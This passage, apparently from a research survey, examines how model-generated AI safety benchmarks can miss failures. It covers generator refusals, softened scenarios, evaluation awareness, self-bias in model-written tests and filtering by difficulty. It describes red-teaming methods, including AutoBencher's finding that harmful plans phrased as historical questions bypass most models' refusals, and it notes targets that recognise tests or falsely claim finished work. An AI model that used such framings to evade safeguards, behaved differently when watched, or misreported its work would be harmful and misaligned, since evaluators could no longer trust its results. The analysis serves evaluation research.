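A seed can also leave a gap within a category that the benchmark includes. Gupta and colleagues gave Opus 4.1 between zero and four example transcripts in their tests of self-preferential bias. In the examples, the target had to choose the best of several items and was told which one it had supposedly written. Without examples, Opus 4.1 wrote subtler tests, such as asking the target to rank three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method similar to Claude's.

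Both kinds of test are reasonable, but the one with explicit labels produced self-preference more reliably in all four models the team tested. Even one example raised the rate. A reader who saw only the category name could not tell which test the score came from.

Human review does not necessarily catch such gaps. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes an agent-safety benchmark in which 960 of the 1,072 scenarios came from automatic expansion. Its developers had two people review ten of these from each of 16 risk subcategories. The reviewers checked whether each scenario was correctly labeled, was realistic and gave the target suitable tools, and they reached the same verdict on whether to pass 147 of the 160. This is useful evidence about the sampled scenarios, but reviewing them could not show whether a risk subcategory was missing from the 16.

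*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) warns that fully automated red-teaming can overlook harms specific to one field and repeat the blind spots of the models it tests. Specialists might notice more of these harms. A pharmacist, for instance, would probably think of a question about a child's medicine sooner than someone working from a general list of AI risks.

### Refusals and softened scenarios

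To test whether a target will help a criminal, a generator has to write what the criminal would say, but its own safety training may stop it. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) describes a system for testing agents on tasks based on American court cases. Song and Qi argue that existing auditor models underestimate catastrophic risk because they either refuse to engage with the most harmful scenarios or fail to draw harmful actions out of the target.

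They make this argument partly to justify building their own auditor, so it needs independent support. Their work does show that refusals can be common. When they asked a Gemini model for 1,000 short examples of manipulative or callous behaviour, only 598 remained after they removed the refusals. But the model was older and the request was unusual, and the number of refusals does not show how much a benchmark's score would change.

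A generator is most likely to refuse to write the scenarios that look most dangerous, and these are often the ones in which a failure would do the most harm. Omitting them could raise or lower the target's measured failure rate. If the target has similar safety training, it may also refuse these requests, so omitting them would raise its rate. A target from a model family with weaker training might comply with many of them, so omitting them would lower its rate and could make the two families look closer in safety than they are.

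Developers already try to work around refusals. Bloom passes the account from its Understanding stage to the later stages, partly to prevent refusals there. SafetyFlow, the automated pipeline described earlier, uses an "uncensored" model to write some of its prompts. These measures can help when a generator refuses openly, because developers can count the refusals and try again.

A softened scenario is harder to notice than a missing one because the benchmark still contains something in the right category. According to Anthropic, early versions of Petri's auditor sometimes stopped after the target's first refusal. The transcript would then look like a pass, although a persistent user might have got a different answer. Other auditors kept pressing the target until it misbehaved. Anthropic revised the auditor's instructions to balance the two, but acknowledged that the balance was still imperfect.

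GPT-5's preference for neutral political questions could be another case of softening, if its training discourages partisan language. It could also reflect a different understanding of the task. Gupta and colleagues did not test either explanation.

### Environments that a generator cannot simulate

In Bloom and Petri, another model usually makes up the target's files, emails and search results as the conversation proceeds. This lets researchers test a model in an imaginary hospital or bank without building one. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that Bloom cannot capture behaviour that depends on real consequences, such as changes to actual files. They also consider it less suitable for checking whether code works or whether a target has completed a task. Bloom could therefore miss a model that often claims to have finished work it has not done.

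Errors in the simulation can also change what a scenario tests. In a whistleblowing experiment, Anthropic tested whether targets would report wrongdoing on their own initiative. The auditor sometimes cast the target as an ordinary assistant, which would raise its concerns with the user and wait for instructions. The auditor then hinted that there might be authorities who should know, so the scenario instead tested whether the target would follow a suggestion.

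#### The same scenarios with a different model in charge

The Bloom team's impression was that Opus 4.1 was better at drawing out behaviour in conversation, while GPT-5 was better at simulating complex technical environments such as coding. To test how much the choice of simulating model mattered, Gupta and colleagues used Claude models with planted weaknesses, which they call quirks. Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each of three quirks. Four different models then ran the scenarios, and Opus 4.1 graded all the transcripts.

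One quirk made the target more and more cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 ran the scenarios, the quirky model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model on the ten-point scale. When the other models ran them, the gap was about 6 points. The scenarios, the target and the judge were the same, so the smaller gap must have come from how GPT-5 conducted the conversations. Testers who relied on GPT-5 alone might have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

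This result shows that a benchmark can include a scenario without the conversation ever creating the conditions for the failure. It does not establish that GPT-5 is a poor tester in general, because it was the most extreme result and the design may have favoured Opus 4.1, which had written the scenarios and was also the judge.

Conversations can also end too soon. In tests of self-preferential bias that allowed up to 25 turns, the evaluator stopped 45% of the conversations early because it prematurely decided that the behaviour had appeared. Any failure that would have emerged later in those conversations went untested.

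#### Realism and evaluation awareness

An unconvincing environment may also reveal to the target that it is being tested. Across Bloom's four published benchmarks, only Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly showed signs of this awareness. Low failure rates are harder to interpret for these models than for the other twelve, because some of their good behaviour may have been a response to the test. Removing conversations that were unrealistic, invalid or showed awareness from one set of 150 with Sonnet 4.5 slightly increased the model's rate of self-preference.

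This measure counts only awareness that the target expresses. A model could recognise a test and leave no sign of it in the transcript.

Making a test more realistic can create a new gap. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter that had the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, the changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several targets also took fewer unprompted actions. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and were surrounded by mundane material, so some targets missed them. A lower score could mean that the target never noticed the situation being tested.

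Petri 3.0 includes an optional add-on called Dish that invents less of the test environment. It can use the target's real system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the real software that surrounds the model in deployment. Anthropic has also integrated Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. These changes address the realism and independence of the tests, but someone still has to think of the scenarios.

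### Results that hold up despite the gaps

Bloom did well at finding weaknesses that researchers had planted, a test that generators should struggle with if they missed most of what matters. Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 ten different quirks, such as flattery or treating inanimate objects as if they had moral worth. They ran 50 conversations with each quirky model and 50 with its ordinary counterpart, and repeated this three times. The models that ran and graded the conversations did not have access to the instructions that produced the quirk.

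Bloom separated the quirky model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks, even without example transcripts. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the quirky one.

This is strong evidence that Opus 4.1 can turn a description of a behaviour into scenarios that reveal it, but much weaker evidence that it would have thought of the behaviour by itself, because the seed contained the same description that the researchers had used to create the quirk. The quirky models were also all Claude models, like the evaluator. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for studying the harder problem of finding hidden behaviours.

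Bloom's judge also agreed fairly well with people. On 40 transcripts that the researchers graded by hand, Opus 4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of any judge, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The team notes that it refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' errors, which probably gave them an advantage. A judge from another model family might have done better with instructions refined on its own errors.

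#### Rankings under different settings

Some of Bloom's rankings also held when the test changed. Bloom ranked four Claude models for self-preferential bias in the same order as the system card that Anthropic published with Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers varied the number of examples, the length of the conversation and the evaluator's reasoning effort, Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration.

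The order of the other three was less stable. Gupta and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the examples and 0.63 when they varied the length, but only 0.38 when they varied the reasoning effort. Opus 4.1 was both the evaluator and one of the four targets, so self-bias could have affected its rank.

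*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used generators from two model families. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four areas of supportive conversation, and GPT-5.4 wrote them for another three. Each target family showed the same characteristic pattern of behaviour in all seven areas, so changing the generator's family does not always change how target families compare.

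The two generators wrote about different areas, so nobody could compare their scenarios for the same area. They also worked from the same template, and people wrote the grading criteria. The patterns were stable in the situations these generators proposed, but both generators could still have missed the same failures.

#### Human-written and model-written questions

A model-written test can make a model look worse than a human-written test does. In the oldest direct comparison of the two, the 2024 audit of Anthropic's questions described earlier, Claude 3 Haiku's power-seeking rate was 25% on the human-written set and 88% on the model-written set. The audit ran the questions four times, and the difference between the two sets was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories.

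A simple classifier could also tell human-written power-seeking questions from model-written ones by content, using the questions' vectors, with 99% accuracy. When a newer generator used the human writers' topics, the gap in answers nearly closed and the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%. The researchers left these topics, such as the American presidency and supervising others, out of their final dataset because the human writers had not covered everything of interest either.

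This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since the original generator was an early version of Claude from 2022. But if the human-written questions are the reference, the model-written ones overstated Haiku's tendency to seek power, which means R_out was lower than R_in in the earlier formula. It would therefore be wrong to assume that a generator's omissions always make the target look safer.

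The 88% figure may be wrong, because the audit also found that the entire answer key for the model-written power-seeking questions was inverted. If the researchers calculated the figure before correcting the key, the true rate would be about 12%, and the model-written questions would have made Haiku look safer after all.

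## Why models tend to do well on tests they wrote

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tend to do better on mathematics and language understanding tests they wrote themselves. Most of the advantage came from mistakes in the answer keys. A smaller part came from the choice of questions, which is the part that bears on coverage. It is much less certain that models have the same advantage on safety tests they wrote.

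### Measuring the advantage

A high score on a model's own test proves little, because the test may just be easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. They do the same for a test written by people, and define self-bias as the difference:

B = A_own / Ā_own − A_human / Ā_human,

where A is the model's accuracy and Ā is the reference group's average. Suppose a model gets 66% on the human-written test and 72% on its own, and the group averages 60% on both. Its relative scores are 1.1 and 1.2, so its self-bias is 0.1.

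The researchers used seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each model wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, including the answer keys, and all seven then took every test. Two widely used human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro, served as the comparison. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

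The seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on any one test must average 1. The average self-bias therefore measures how far the typical model scored above the group average on the test it wrote. In mathematics, the typical model got about 10% more answers right, or roughly 66% where the group averaged 60%.

The figures for individual models are less reliable. Some models did worse on nearly all the model-written tests than on the human-written one, which looks like the opposite of self-bias. The researchers found statistical signs that these models had seen the human-written questions in training, with two of the seven models showing signs on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. This contamination raises a model's score on the human-written test, which makes its self-bias look too small and the other models' self-bias look too large. These errors cancel out in the average.

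### Wrong answers, familiar topics and familiar wording

Yuan and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time. To measure the effect of wrong labels, they kept the human-written questions but used the model's answers as the key. For style, they had the model reword the human-written questions and kept the human key. For question domain (what the questions are about), they used the model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini reword them and supply the answers. Human annotators would have been better but too expensive.

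| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts. In both subjects, that sum is larger than the self-bias measured directly, so the parts probably overlap and the percentages are only a rough guide.

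Errors in an answer key help the model that wrote it, because the model tends to make the same mistakes when it takes the test. If it writes 12 in the key for a question whose answer is 14, it will probably answer 12 when tested and be marked correct. A better model that answers 14 will be marked wrong.

The researchers also prove that this kind of advantage can't be negative on average. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y to a question, and let T be the number of models. The average score when each model marks itself, minus the average score when the key comes from a randomly chosen model in the group, is

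(1 / 2T²) × Σ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²,

summed over all pairs of models and all answers. A sum of squares is never below zero. For example, suppose one model answers 12 nine times out of ten and otherwise 14, and a second model does the reverse. Each model agrees with its own key 82% of the time and with the other's key 18% of the time. It makes no difference which answer is correct.

#### Why question domain is the coverage gap

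Wrong labels and familiar wording are faults in the questions on the test. An expert could correct the answer key, and another model could reword the questions. Question domain affects which questions are written in the first place. If a model is good at algebra and bad at geometry, and it writes very few geometry questions, its score goes up even if every question is clear and every answer in the key is correct.

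This is the error described earlier, p × (R_out − R_in), or the milder version in which the benchmark includes a topic but gives it too little weight. The experiment cannot distinguish the two because it measures only their effect on the score.

The effect of question domain was small in both subjects, but the generators had little freedom to leave things out. They wrote 50 questions for each sub-task on a list that people had drawn up. Algebra was one of the mathematics sub-tasks, so every model had to cover it, though a model could still neglect some kinds of algebra problem. Many safety generators also propose the categories, so they could omit much more, and their question-domain effect could well be larger.

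Using o3-mini adds some uncertainty, because any mistakes in its answers would affect the measurement and because it comes from the same developer as two of the seven generators.

### Mixing several generators

Yuan and colleagues designed a remedy, also called Silencer, that combines tests from several generators. It has four steps:

1. Merged attributes: each generator lists the ways in which questions can vary, such as topic, with possible values for each. Every generator then sees all the lists and merges the best entries into the list it will use.
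2. Cross-paraphrasing: a generator chosen at random rewords each question.
3. Label calibration: all the generators answer each question, and the one that wrote it reconsiders its own answer after reading theirs.
4. Weighted ensemble: the method mixes the tests into one benchmark, taking more questions from the tests that agree best with the mixture.

The fourth step starts by giving every test the same weight and calculating each model's score on the mixture. It then computes the correlation between the models' scores on each test and their scores on the mixture. Each test's new weight is proportional to its correlation, and a test with a negative correlation gets almost no weight. The new weights change the mixture, so the method repeats the calculation until the weights converge.

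The researchers tested the remedy on three subjects, now including commonsense reasoning, and with two ways of generating questions. Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated benchmarks and on the human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The remedy required the models to process about 30% more text.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing the tests. In mathematics, with the better of the two generation methods, self-bias started at 0.121. Merging the attributes reduced it only to 0.118, and the first three steps together reduced it to 0.100. Mixing the tests with equal weights reduced it to 0.022, and weighting them by agreement reduced it to 0.014.

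Dilution explains some of this. In an equal mixture of seven tests, each model wrote a seventh of the questions, so any advantage on its own questions counts for only a seventh of the score. But the correlation with the human-written mathematics test also rose, from 0.786 to 0.939, which shows that the mixture was a better test in other ways.

#### When the generators share an omission

A mixture can have no self-bias and still have a serious coverage gap. If no generator proposes a topic, merging the lists doesn't add it. Because the tests all lack the same questions, they agree with one another, and the weighting step doesn't detect the gap. Jiang and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models produce similar output, so shared omissions are a realistic concern.

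The weighting can even make matters worse when one generator does include the missing topic. Take families X and Y from the earlier example. X fails 2% of the time in four categories and 30% in questions about children's medicine, and Y fails 5% of the time everywhere. Add a family Z that fails 8% of the time everywhere. Each family writes a test and takes all three, but only Z's test covers children's medicine, which makes up a fifth of its questions. The safety scores are:

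| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written by X and Y | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| Test written by Z | 92.4% | 95% | 92% |

Z's test is the only accurate one, but it gives a different result for X than the other two tests do. Repeating the weighting procedure until the weights stop changing cuts the weight of Z's test from a third to about 8%, and children's medicine falls from 6.7% of the mixture to 1.5%. X's true failure rate is 7.6%, but it appears as 3.9% with equal weights and 2.4% with the new ones.

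In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, agreement was a good guide. Tests that got more weight generally had results closer to those of the human-written benchmark (a correlation of 0.965). This should hold when the generators have different faults, because the faults then partly cancel out. Agreement fails as a guide when most generators share a fault, because the one without it then looks like the outlier.

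### Translation, where there is no single right answer

Wrong answer keys caused most of the self-bias in mathematics, so the bias might disappear in tasks without an answer key. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied one such task, machine translation, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts for each language direction, on a wide range of topics and in different styles. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations from 1 to 6.

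The researchers converted the grades to ranks, with 1 as the best. They define a model's self-bias as the rank it gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two, so a negative number means that it favours itself. The average ranks for translations into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo were:

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
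| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model ranks first on the benchmark it created. Gemini's self-bias, for example, is 1.222 minus the average of 1.509 and 1.457, or −0.261. The pattern held for every model in all four languages, except Gemini in Kurdish, where its self-bias was about zero.

This definition uses the other two models as the standard, whereas Silencer uses a human-written test. Those models have biases too, so the result shows how far each model's assessment of itself differs from the other two models' assessment of it, but not which assessment is right.

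#### Writing the test and grading it

A model that writes a test and also grades it can favour itself at both steps. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing by keeping the model-written texts but having a separate program, MetricX-QE, score the translations. They isolated the effect of grading by having the models grade translations of texts written by people.

| Self-bias, translating into English | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
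|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writing and grading | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

For all three models, the bias from writing was smaller than the bias from grading. A model that both wrote and graded a test had a larger self-bias than one that only wrote it. The first two rows can't be added to get the third, partly because the grading experiment used different texts. Judges in safety tests can have a similar grading bias, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly lenient towards their own families.

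Google makes both MetricX-QE and Gemini. A general bias toward Gemini's translations would not explain the result, because the measure compares Gemini's rank on texts it wrote with its rank on texts other models wrote, and MetricX-QE scored the translations of both.

#### Leaving out what the model cannot answer

In the main experiment, the generator also had to supply a model translation of each text. Xu and colleagues suspected that this would cause translatability bias, their term for a model avoiding texts that it can't translate well. They tested this by asking for the texts alone. Gemini's Bemba texts had a translation error score of 8.49 when it wrote only the text and 2.73 when it also had to supply a translation. The difference was in the same direction but much smaller for GPT (5.33 and 4.76) and Claude (4.07 and 3.89).

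Translatability bias shows how an ordinary instruction can create a coverage gap. Gemini had to provide an answer, and the texts it wrote under that condition were easier to translate, even though nobody told it to avoid difficult ones.

The self-bias remained after the instruction was removed. In Bemba, Gemini's shrank slightly, from −0.591 to −0.515, while GPT's and Claude's grew. The researchers think the remaining bias comes from each model's writing habits, which are strongest in languages it handles poorly. Gemini got stuck repeating itself in 22.3% of its Aymara and Bemba texts, compared with 5.8% for GPT and none for Claude. It was also somewhat better than the others at repairing its own broken texts. In one text about mobile phones, it repeated a single Aymara word dozens of times, then translated the whole string as "various other activities".

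The effect was smaller when the texts were more varied. The researchers took each model's 200 texts and compared the 50 most similar to the rest with the 50 least similar. The bias from writing shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT. For Claude it went from −0.205 to 0.045, so the bias in its own favor disappeared.

Self-bias was also weaker when the models wrote in English. When they translated their English texts into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias stayed within about 0.15 of zero. On open-ended chat questions in English, Gemini and Claude had almost no self-bias, but GPT's was −0.205, close to its −0.218 on questions in Bemba. Safety tests in English may therefore avoid much of the effect of repetitive writing, but probably not for every model.

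The bias matters less when the models being tested are far apart in quality. All three generators ranked the same three open models in the same order: Gemma 3, then Mistral Large, then Qwen3.

### Which way self-bias runs in a safety test

Both studies measured ability, and there are good reasons not to apply their results directly to safety. Safety prompts usually have no answer key of the kind math problems have. Instead, a judge decides whether the response was harmful, so the largest part of the self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiment has no direct equivalent. A judge could make the same mistakes as the target about what is harmful, but that is a grading problem and can arise even if people wrote the prompts.

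The choice of topics and wording could still affect the results, and even a small effect could matter. A difference of two percentage points is minor for a mathematics score of 70%, but large for a failure rate of 5%.

The direction of the effect is harder to predict. A generator might write prompts that its own model family handles well. If its developers trained it to recognise certain dangers, it may list those same dangers when writing a test, and its family may also have learned to refuse them. There could also be an equivalent of translatability bias. A generator that has to supply an example of a safe response may leave out situations for which it can't identify one.

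A model could also do worse on safety tests it wrote, because the generator's task is to make the target fail. It may be especially good at finding the excuse or line of argument that works on a model like itself. Its refusals to write the most blatant requests could have the same effect, as the previous section explained.

In the earlier example, a test without questions about children's medicine understates family X's failure rate, reporting 2% instead of 7.6%. If a generator from family X instead finds that weakness and devotes half the test to it, the reported rate is 16%, which is much too high.

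A model's rank on a safety test it helped build doesn't by itself show whether building the test gave it an advantage. DeepSeek-V3 helped build the SafetyFlow benchmark and placed tenth on it, but its rank on an independent test could be higher or lower and would have to be measured.

#### A test built from a model's own failures

A test's design could work against self-bias. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had one model write reasoning problems about finding the flaw in a text, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest. A second model tried to solve each problem, and a third checked that it was fair. Whenever the second model succeeded, the first wrote a harder version, and a problem normally joined the benchmark once the second model failed it. Models from the same family filled all three roles, so each family's benchmark consisted largely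 of problems that the family had got wrong.

Selecting problems that a model family fails could offset its advantage from having written them. Yoa and colleagues built tests this way with GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models. But their main results average each model's accuracy over all four families' tests, which doesn't show whether a family does better or worse on its own tests. Many safety-test generators also search for failures, so their tests may be more like these than like ordinary mathematics tests.

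#### What safety studies have found

The most direct measurement comes from *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese. It is based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Models wrote harmful requests that would break each guideline, and models from several families turned each request into a conversation that gradually leads up to it. Two judge models scored the responses from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

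The researchers could check for self-bias in three families that had both written conversations and taken the test: Claude, Gemini and Qwen. For each family, they sampled 300 items written by that family and 300 written by others. They subtracted each model's average score, to allow for some models being safer overall, and each item's average score, to allow for some items being easier. A positive difference would mean the family looked safer on its own items than on the others.

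None of the three differences was positive. Gemini's was −0.05 and Qwen's was −0.09, both too small to distinguish from zero. Claude's was −1.11 on the ten-point scale, which was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Claude models therefore appeared less safe, relative to other models, on conversations that a Claude model had written.

Claude's lower adjusted scores on items its own family wrote may mean that it was good at finding its own weak points, but the adjustment for difficulty could also produce them. Suppose Claude models scored 9 on every conversation, whoever wrote it, and the conversations Claude wrote were milder, so that models in general scored 1.1 points higher on them. After the adjustment, Claude would appear to do 1.1 points worse on its own family's items, although it behaved the same throughout.

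This is plausible for two reasons. The Claude models averaged 8.81, so they had little room to score higher on easy items. The researchers also discarded conversations that a generator had refused to write, which could have left Claude with a milder set. Either way, the study provides no evidence that models look safer on tests written by their own family. It covers only one subject in one language, and GPT models wrote none of the conversations.

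*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tests whether models treat users differently because of their sex, race or religion. Its method repeatedly rewrites questions and keeps those that draw the most biased answers from a particular model. The researchers ran it on five models and used the surviving questions to test nine others. The rate of biased answers did not differ significantly between questions from a model's own family and questions from other families.

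But GPT-5-mini wrote all the questions in this case. The "family" of a question seems to mean the family of the model whose answers guided the search. The result suggests that questions that expose one family's biases tend to expose other families' biases too, but it does not show which questions a generator from a different family would have written.

GPT-5 had the lowest overall bias on this test, which was written and graded by GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the same family. Staab and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 regrade the answers about sex, and the grades changed little, so lenient grading is unlikely to explain GPT-5's result. GPT-5-mini may have written questions that suited GPT-5, or GPT-5 may simply be less biased. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a second set of questions written by a model from another family.

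Even a reliable estimate of self-bias would miss some coverage gaps, because a gap can benefit a model family other than the generator's own. If a GPT model writes no prompts about the situations in which Qwen models fail, Qwen models will score better than they should, yet GPT's self-bias could be zero. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics and language experiments, every model took every other model's test. Detecting such gaps in safety benchmarks requires a similar crossed test, in which every target family receives every generator's prompts.

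## How selection and grading change what a benchmark covers

A benchmark can miss a failure even when the generator proposes the right situation and writes a good prompt for it. Developers discard many of the generated prompts, and a judge then decides which answers count as failures. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides an evaluation into selecting the items, scoring the answers and aggregating the scores. Both selection and scoring can hide a weakness that the original prompts would have exposed.

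### What ordinary filters remove

Most pipelines remove near-duplicate prompts. Suppose two questions ask how much ibuprofen to give a child, and one gives the child's weight in pounds while the other uses kilograms. If model family X gets the dose wrong only when it has to convert from pounds, and the filter keeps only the kilogram question, the benchmark no longer tests for that failure. Deniz and colleagues point out that small changes in phrasing can change a model's response even when the intent stays the same. Their pipeline, SSP-Bench, drops a prompt only if its similarity to another exceeds 0.95, which is much less aggressive than SafetyFlow's threshold of 0.75.

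Validity checks remove prompts that seem unclear, unrealistic or off topic. A language model often does the checking and may reject a scenario simply because it is unusual.

Other filters use models' answers. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes the filters in METABENCH, a method for shortening tests of ability. They drop questions that nearly every model answers the same way, that are very easy, or whose results correlate poorly with the total score. The correlation filter would be risky in a safety benchmark. If the safest of ten models is the only one to fail a prompt, passing that prompt correlates negatively with the total score. The filter would then discard the prompt, although it may be the only evidence of that model's characteristic weakness.

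### Selecting prompts by difficulty

Developers often keep only the prompts that a reference model fails, because a test that every model passes is not very informative. The benchmark then mostly covers the reference model's weaknesses.

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 prompts, and three models from families X, Y and Z each fail 500 of them. Any two of the models have 100 failures in common, and all three fail the same 20 prompts. The models are equally safe on the full set, but their failure rates after filtering depend on which models did the filtering:

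| Prompts kept | Number | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Those X fails | 500 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Those X or Y fails | 900 | 56% | 56% | 20% |

Adding Y to the reference set makes the comparison between X and Y fair, but Z now looks almost three times as safe as either. The filter removed 320 of Z's 500 failures because neither X nor Y failed those prompts.

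Developers can leave the reference model out of the results, but its relatives may still be at a disadvantage. If a newer model from family X also fails 500 of the original prompts, including 300 that the older model failed, it will fail 60% of the 500 prompts selected because the older model failed them.

#### Evidence from tests of ability

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 models and four language-understanding tasks. They filtered the examples with an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

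Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for every model, but the rankings changed with the choice of filtering model. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filtering model. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%.

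Some of the changes in rank may have been noise, because scores on the hardest sets were close together and not far above chance. Phang and colleagues also found that the filter kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labels human annotators disagreed about. A safety benchmark filtered this way might contain too many borderline requests, where it is unclear whether the model should refuse.

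These models are now very old, but newer work has found a related problem. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examined multiple-choice legal questions that a model should not be able to answer from the options alone. The researchers filtered the questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% right. The filter removed the clues that Haiku could use but left many that GPT-5.6 could use.

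The effect on a family's score can also be negligible. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar test, used a panel of models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek to choose its items. To check whether this put a family at a disadvantage, the researchers rescored that family's models on items that at least two of the other four panel members had failed. OpenAI's scores changed by −0.014 and Google's by +0.022, both less than the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04. A panel of five families may therefore avoid most of the disadvantage to its members. The check cannot detect failures specific to a family outside the panel, because items that only such a family would fail never entered the test.

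### AutoBencher's search for hard topics

Some systems use difficulty to decide what to write next as well as what to keep. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, treat building a benchmark as an optimisation problem: they state what makes a good test, then search for topics that score well by that standard. For tests of ability, they choose a topic c to maximise

J(c) = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability,

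with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10. Difficulty is 1 minus the best model's accuracy, and separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean. To calculate novelty, they use the models' results on older tests to predict their results on the new one, then subtract the rank correlation between predicted and actual results from 1. The topic also has to be important, which for most subjects means that its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

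The novelty term gives a higher score to topics on which a model family does unexpectedly badly. For example, Gemini Pro fell from an average rank of 6 on existing economics tests to 16 on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production.

The safety version has a simpler objective:

J(c) = 1 − average refusal rate,

provided that the topic is harmful. It has no term for novelty or separability. The search works as follows:

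1. The generator, GPT-4 Turbo, proposes ten topics after reading a list of earlier topics and how often a model refused requests about them.
2. The researchers remove any topics that are not harmful.
3. The generator writes ten prompts for each remaining topic.
4. A candidate model answers them, and its refusal rates go on the list.
5. After ten rounds, the system calculates J for each topic and writes a larger set of prompts for the best one.

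A run costs about $15. Human raters considered 98.4% of the safety prompts harmful. The prompts had an attack success rate of 38%, compared with 28% for HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The search also found that every model except Claude 3 failed on requests that presented a harmful plan as a question about a similar historical event.

#### Which weaknesses the search favours

The safety objective is an average over models, so it gives higher scores to weaknesses that many models share. The panel had ten models: four GPT, two Claude, two Llama and two Mistral. A topic on which the two Claude models always comply and the others never do scores 20%, so it ranks below a topic on which every model complies 30% of the time. If the four GPT models are the ones that always comply, the topic scores 40% and ranks above it. A weakness specific to one family therefore raises the score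 more when that family has more models on the panel.

The choice of candidate models also affects what a benchmark covers. Li and colleagues ran the safety search against Claude, GPT and Mixtral models but not Llama models. Llama's failures could therefore affect topics' final scores but could not guide the search towards new topics.

Chance also affects what a benchmark covers. When the researchers made the generator's output more random, the search had trouble finding topics that were hard for Claude models, and the average attack success rate fell from 38.7% to 35.6%. Someone who saw only that run might have overestimated Claude's safety.

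Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 3.1 405B as the generator produced almost the same average, 38.9%. That is encouraging, but two sets of topics with the same average can expose different families. Li and colleagues suggest adding diversity and coverage as objectives in future work.

### How SSP-Bench chooses its prompts

SSP-Bench bases its safety prompts on outside material and does not rely on a single candidate model. For each topic, the generator receives prompts from existing red-teaming collections and records from AIAAIC, a database of incidents and controversies involving AI. One record describes criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice to authorise a fraudulent transfer of $243,000. The generator then writes new requests about the same kinds of harm.

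Incident records can suggest dangers that a model would not list by itself, but they cover only harms that somebody noticed and reported. The instructions also limit the material to direct requests of one to three sentences, which would exclude failures that emerge only in a long conversation.

The pipeline also rewrites prompts with eight mutation operators, which change the wording but are supposed to preserve the harmful intent. Deniz and colleagues do not name the operators. Of the 1,768 prompts in the final safety benchmark, 938 are mutated and 830 come directly from the incident-based generation.

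#### Three gates and two panels

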